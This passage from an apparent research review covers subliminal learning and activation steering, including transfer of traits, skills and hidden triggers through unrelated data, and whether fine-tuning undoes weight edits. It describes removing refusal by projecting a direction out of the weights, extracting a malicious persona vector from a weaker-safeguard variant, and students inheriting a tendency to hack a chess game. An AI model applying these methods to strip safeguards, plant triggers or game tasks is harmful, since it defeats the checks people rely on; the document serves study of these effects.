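Studies also disagree about how LoRA rank affects transfer. Nief and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as the rank increased, with the best rank being 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 when the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank. The weak transfer that Nief and colleagues saw at low ranks may therefore have come from learning rates that were too small. Neither study found transfer under full fine-tuning, which the 2026 paper tested with about 26,000 examples.

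Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning from prompted teachers in three models. With steered teachers, full fine-tuning moved the student towards the vector, though less than LoRA did. Morgulis and Hewitt's steered teachers also passed on their biases under full fine-tuning, and Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia by full fine-tuning with SGD. Transfer therefore does not always require LoRA, and the title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates the restriction.

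A plausible reason for the difference is that a low-rank update has few ways to fit the numbers. The simplest may be a shift in one direction that slightly improves many predictions and also carries the trait. In Nief and colleagues' students, the strongest single direction of each LoRA update was enough to produce most of the effect at ranks below 64. Full fine-tuning can fit the same numbers through many separate changes, none of which has to resemble the teacher's vector. Even full fine-tuning seems to reproduce the teacher's change more easily when that change is a single vector.

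### Capabilities that a vector reproduces only partly

The original model can already express a preference for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether students could also acquire skills from unrelated text. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6 35B, to predict the outputs of a small, randomly weighted neural network that turned four whole numbers into four others. No model could have learned this function from its original training data. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed any output that contained digits or referred to the task.

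Accuracy here is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38, better than the best linear formula (0.27). The student reached that score only when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the words the teacher chose scored zero, though it did learn to answer with four numbers, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases. The format passed through ordinary text much more easily than the skill did. Habits also transferred more easily than skills when researchers swapped caches.

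In a second task, a teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. Unlike in the first task, a student could learn this from the teacher's chosen tokens alone. Trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions, the student improved from 27.3% to 44.1%. With LoRA restricted to the attention layers in both models, it reached 59.8%.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could do the same by training one directly on correct examples of each task. They added it at the best single layer, at the last token of the prompt. The table compares it with the best student.

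| Test | Student | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole numbers as in training | R² 0.38 | R² 0.39 |
| Random network, inputs shifted by one half | R² 0.29 | R² 0.11 |
| Random network, inputs written as words | R² 0.16 | R² −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

On the random network, the vector and the student scored equally on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones. The vector may have adjusted the model to the trained inputs, while the student learned something closer to the function. On letter counting, the vector did better than the student with LoRA in all layers but clearly worse than the attention-only student. The vector's failure on higher counts is informative because the original model did no better there, at 0.1%.

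The comparison doesn't rule out a larger role for vectors, because it tested only one vector, at one layer and one token, and using one vector per layer can do much more. The vector also came from correct examples of the task, not from the student's activations. A more direct test of how much the student relies on a constant vector would be to subtract the student's average shift and measure how much of its skill remains.

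A simple intervention in the teacher can be enough to produce complex behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a single vector to make Qwen3.6 27B cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game. Students trained on the steered teacher's number predictions tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. In another experiment, a teacher learned by fine-tuning to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour by redirecting attention to a trigger, so this result alone doesn't show whether the students learned more than a vector.

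## Further training and changed models: which effects persist

Developers often keep training a model after someone has changed its behaviour. If they steer at run time, they can extract a new vector after each round of training. If they write the steering into the weights instead, they can't update it in copies that other people download and fine-tune.

### Writing a steering operation into the weights

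A fixed steering vector can be built into the weights only as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that always equals 1 (*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, 2024). Editing an existing output matrix W can't add the same vector for every input, because W returns zero when its input is zero.

Linear operations on the activation can go into the existing matrices. The most common one removes the activation's component along a unit vector d:

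h′ = h − d(dᵀh) = (I − ddᵀ)h

The residual stream h is a sum of contributions W_k z_k, where z_k is the input to the output matrix W_k. Projecting the sum gives the same result as projecting each term:

(I − ddᵀ) Σ_k W_k z_k = Σ_k [(I − ddᵀ)W_k] z_k

Replacing every W with (I − ddᵀ)W therefore has the same effect as projecting d out of the stream at run time. For example, if d = (1, 0), the edit sets the first row of each matrix to zero.

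*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proves that the run-time projection and the weight edit are equivalent, taking one contribution to the stream at a time. The proof requires that all earlier contributions are projected too. The run-time projection must therefore act at every layer and token, and the weight edit must cover every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, including the embeddings. The equivalence can fail in some Gemma models because they normalise a component's output before adding it to the stream, which can reintroduce a component along d.

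Removing a direction at only one layer has a much more limited effect. *Representation Tuning*, a 2024 forum post, describes training an honesty direction out of layer 14 of Llama 2 13B Chat. The activations' similarity to that direction fell to zero at layer 14 but followed the usual pattern at the other layers.

A strength a between 0 and 1 gives a partial edit, (I − a ddᵀ)W, and changing the minus to a plus amplifies the direction. Both versions scale each component's output along d once. Scaling the whole stream along d after every layer would compound the effect, so with a = 0.5 an early contribution would shrink to an eighth after three layers. Unlike adding a vector, amplification can only strengthen what the model already writes along d.

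### How much behaviour reverted

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote two kinds of edit into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed a refusal direction, fully in the three Llama models and partially in Qwen3 14B and SOLAR 10.7B. The other amplified a brevity direction. They then trained all the weights, either by supervised training on 262,144 general instruction examples or by preference-based training, which used reinforcement learning with a reward model.

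The table shows how much of each edit's effect on behaviour reverted. A figure of 100% means the behaviour returned to the original model's level, and a negative figure means further training strengthened the effect.

| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, preference-based | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
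| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | −18% | −9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | −1% | −22% | −2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 2% | 71% | −13% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 104% | 11% | 103% | 4% |
| Mean | 69% | 2% | 27% | −3% |

On average, the refusal edit lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised training after the edit raised it to 61%, while preference-based training left it at 7%. The brevity edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Answers averaged 69 tokens after supervised training and 59 after preference-based training.

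Glass and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly the training opposed each edit. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, whereas few examples in either data set directly opposed brevity. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since SOLAR's brevity disappeared under supervised training anyway. The researchers did not vary the share of refusals in the data. They also warn against comparing the two training methods, which used different data and settings, including a learning rate for the chat model that was ten times lower in preference-based training.

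The refusal edit still had some effect after supervised training. Unedited models given the same training refused 94% of the harmful requests on average, and each one refused more often than its edited counterpart. Even for SOLAR, where the table shows complete reversion, the unedited model refused 79% of the requests and the edited model 62%. The paper reports no comparison with unedited models for answer length under supervised training, so the extra shortening in two Llama models may come from the training data.

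### What training did to the edited weights

To see whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues examined dᵀW, a row of numbers that gives how strongly each input makes the matrix W write along d. They defined a recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

The subscripts stand for the original model, the model just after the edit, and the edited model after further training. A ρ of 0 means that the strength of writing along d has stayed where the edit put it, and 1 means that it has returned to its original level. Over 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. Even in the runs where supervised training restored most of the refusals, it averaged 0.010.

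ρ can be small even if training changed the weights along the steered direction, because it compares only lengths. Suppose a partial edit leaves a row of length 3. A perpendicular change of length 0.3 increases the length only to 3.015, so ρ barely changes. The researchers therefore also measured the training update itself, U = W_ft − W_steer. Its size along d averaged 1.21% of the original row, compared with 0.55% for random directions. The ratio between the two, calculated for each run and then averaged, was 2.9.

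Training therefore changed the steered direction more than a typical one, but a larger change did not mean that more of the original behaviour returned. For the refusal edit, the steered direction changed 4.1 times as much as a typical one under preference-based training, where almost nothing reverted, and 2.5 times as much under supervised training. The paper gives no ratio for unedited models, so training might change these directions more than average even without an edit.

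To reverse a full projection, training would have to restore the original row, dᵀW_orig, so dᵀU would have to point in the same direction as that row. In the six runs with full projection, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.071. At that angle, an update 2% as long as the original row would restore only about 0.14% of it. In a direct measurement over all 20 runs, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%.

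### How behaviour can return while the edit remains

The projection removes one direction from what the model writes to the residual stream, but other directions can still carry the information that a request is harmful. Further training can connect that information to refusal through another direction, or strengthen components that already contributed to refusal. Either could happen through changes to the query, key, value or MLP input matrices, which the study did not measure.

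Further training can also cancel a partial edit or an amplification without changing the edited matrix. Suppose the brevity edit multiplies a component's output along d by 1.5. If training then reduces the component's input signal by a third, its output along d returns to the original level.

Glass and colleagues conclude that training works around the edit. Their measurements make a wholesale reversal very unlikely, but they don't rule out that refusal still travels along d, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect if it acts on the right input. Suppose a matrix has two inputs, and only the second differs between harmful and harmless requests. The original row dᵀW is (10, 0.2), the edit sets it to (0, 0), and training changes it to (0, 0.2). Then ρ and the cosine are both 0.02, and training has reversed only 0.04% of the edit, but it has completely restored the difference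 along d between the two kinds of request.

Projecting out d again at run time, in every layer of the retrained model, would test this. If refusals disappeared again, the behaviour would still depend on that direction. The test needs a random direction as a control, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, where removing the fitted direction reduced the target behaviour from 21 of 50 answers to 9, and from 23 to 5 in a second split. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but had no detectable effect on the behaviour.

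The compensating route is unknown, because Glass and colleagues ran neither the second projection nor any patching between the edited model and its retrained version. If refusals survived the second projection, such patching could locate the route. Researchers would copy the edited model's activations into the retrained model on harmful requests, first for whole layers and then for groups of heads and MLPs. Groups whose replacement removed the refusal would contain candidates for the new route, and reverse patching and path patching could narrow these down. Running the same patches on the original model would indicate whether training had reused an existing circuit.

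### Side effects of steering a fine-tuned model

Further training can also change what a steering vector does. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. An overall score can hide this difference because it doesn't show which outputs changed.

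One hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions, so a vector for one behaviour also affects others. Fine-tuning may also leave less bias for the vector to suppress. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), the unsteered chat model already refused to answer the prompts about race and religion, so there were no stereotyped answers for a vector to change.

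Other results are more favourable to steering against bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used steering vectors to improve scores on a bias benchmark by 12.8% on average, with less effect on general knowledge than the three other methods they tested. But these aggregate scores don't show whether the vectors suppressed the intended outputs.

The effects of steering can also depend on whether it is applied during or after training. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reports on models trained to learn new facts. Steering against hallucination after training reduced invented answers to the baseline level, but substantially lowered accuracy on both general knowledge and the new facts. Steering during training reduced hallucination as much, while largely preserving general knowledge and lowering accuracy on the new facts only slightly.

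### A vector from a fine-tuned variant

Developers sometimes can't extract a vector from the model they want to study. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract a persona vector for malicious behaviour from gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write the malicious answers that the usual method needs. A publicly available fine-tuned variant with weaker safeguards did write them. On a 0–100 scale for the trait, the variant's malicious answers averaged 56 and its ordinary answers averaged 4.

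Adding the variant's vector to the unmodified model gave a trait score of 62 at the best setting, with a standard deviation of 44, so scores varied widely between answers. Some refusals also remained. They appeared in the model's written reasoning, which described the answer as becoming harmful and then switched to a refusal.

The original model's later layers can therefore respond to a direction that could not be extracted from its own answers. The extraction failed because the model refused to supply examples. Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment direction also had some effect in a model that shared only its pretraining with the source. However, Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same size for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b itself scored the answers. Their experiment shows that the vector can transfer, but not that it uses the same circuit in both models.

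### What an internal route predicts about persistence

Researchers who know the direction and the matrices that write to it can tell exactly which weight change would reverse a projection, but not whether further training will restore the behaviour by other means. The refusal edit started from the same route in both kinds of further training, but only supervised training reversed most of the effect, so knowing the route was not enough to predict the result. The result also depends on the training data and settings, and on any other components that can produce the behaviour.

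Knowing the route is more useful for predicting how a retrained model will respond to further steering, because projecting out d again should work only if the behaviour still depends on d. The original edit may be visible in the weights whether or not that dependence remains, so inspecting the weights can't replace a new test of behaviour.

How a direction was added to the weights may also affect how well it resists later steering. In *Representation Tuning*, a model trained to align its activations with an honesty vector resisted steering towards dishonesty better than the original did, while a model trained on honest answers showed no such resistance. That result comes from one model and covers later steering, not later training. A similar experiment on brevity would take an edited model and a fine-tuned one that give equally short answers, then train both on the same new data. Glass and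 colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned for brevity, so their study can't show which kind of change lasts longer.
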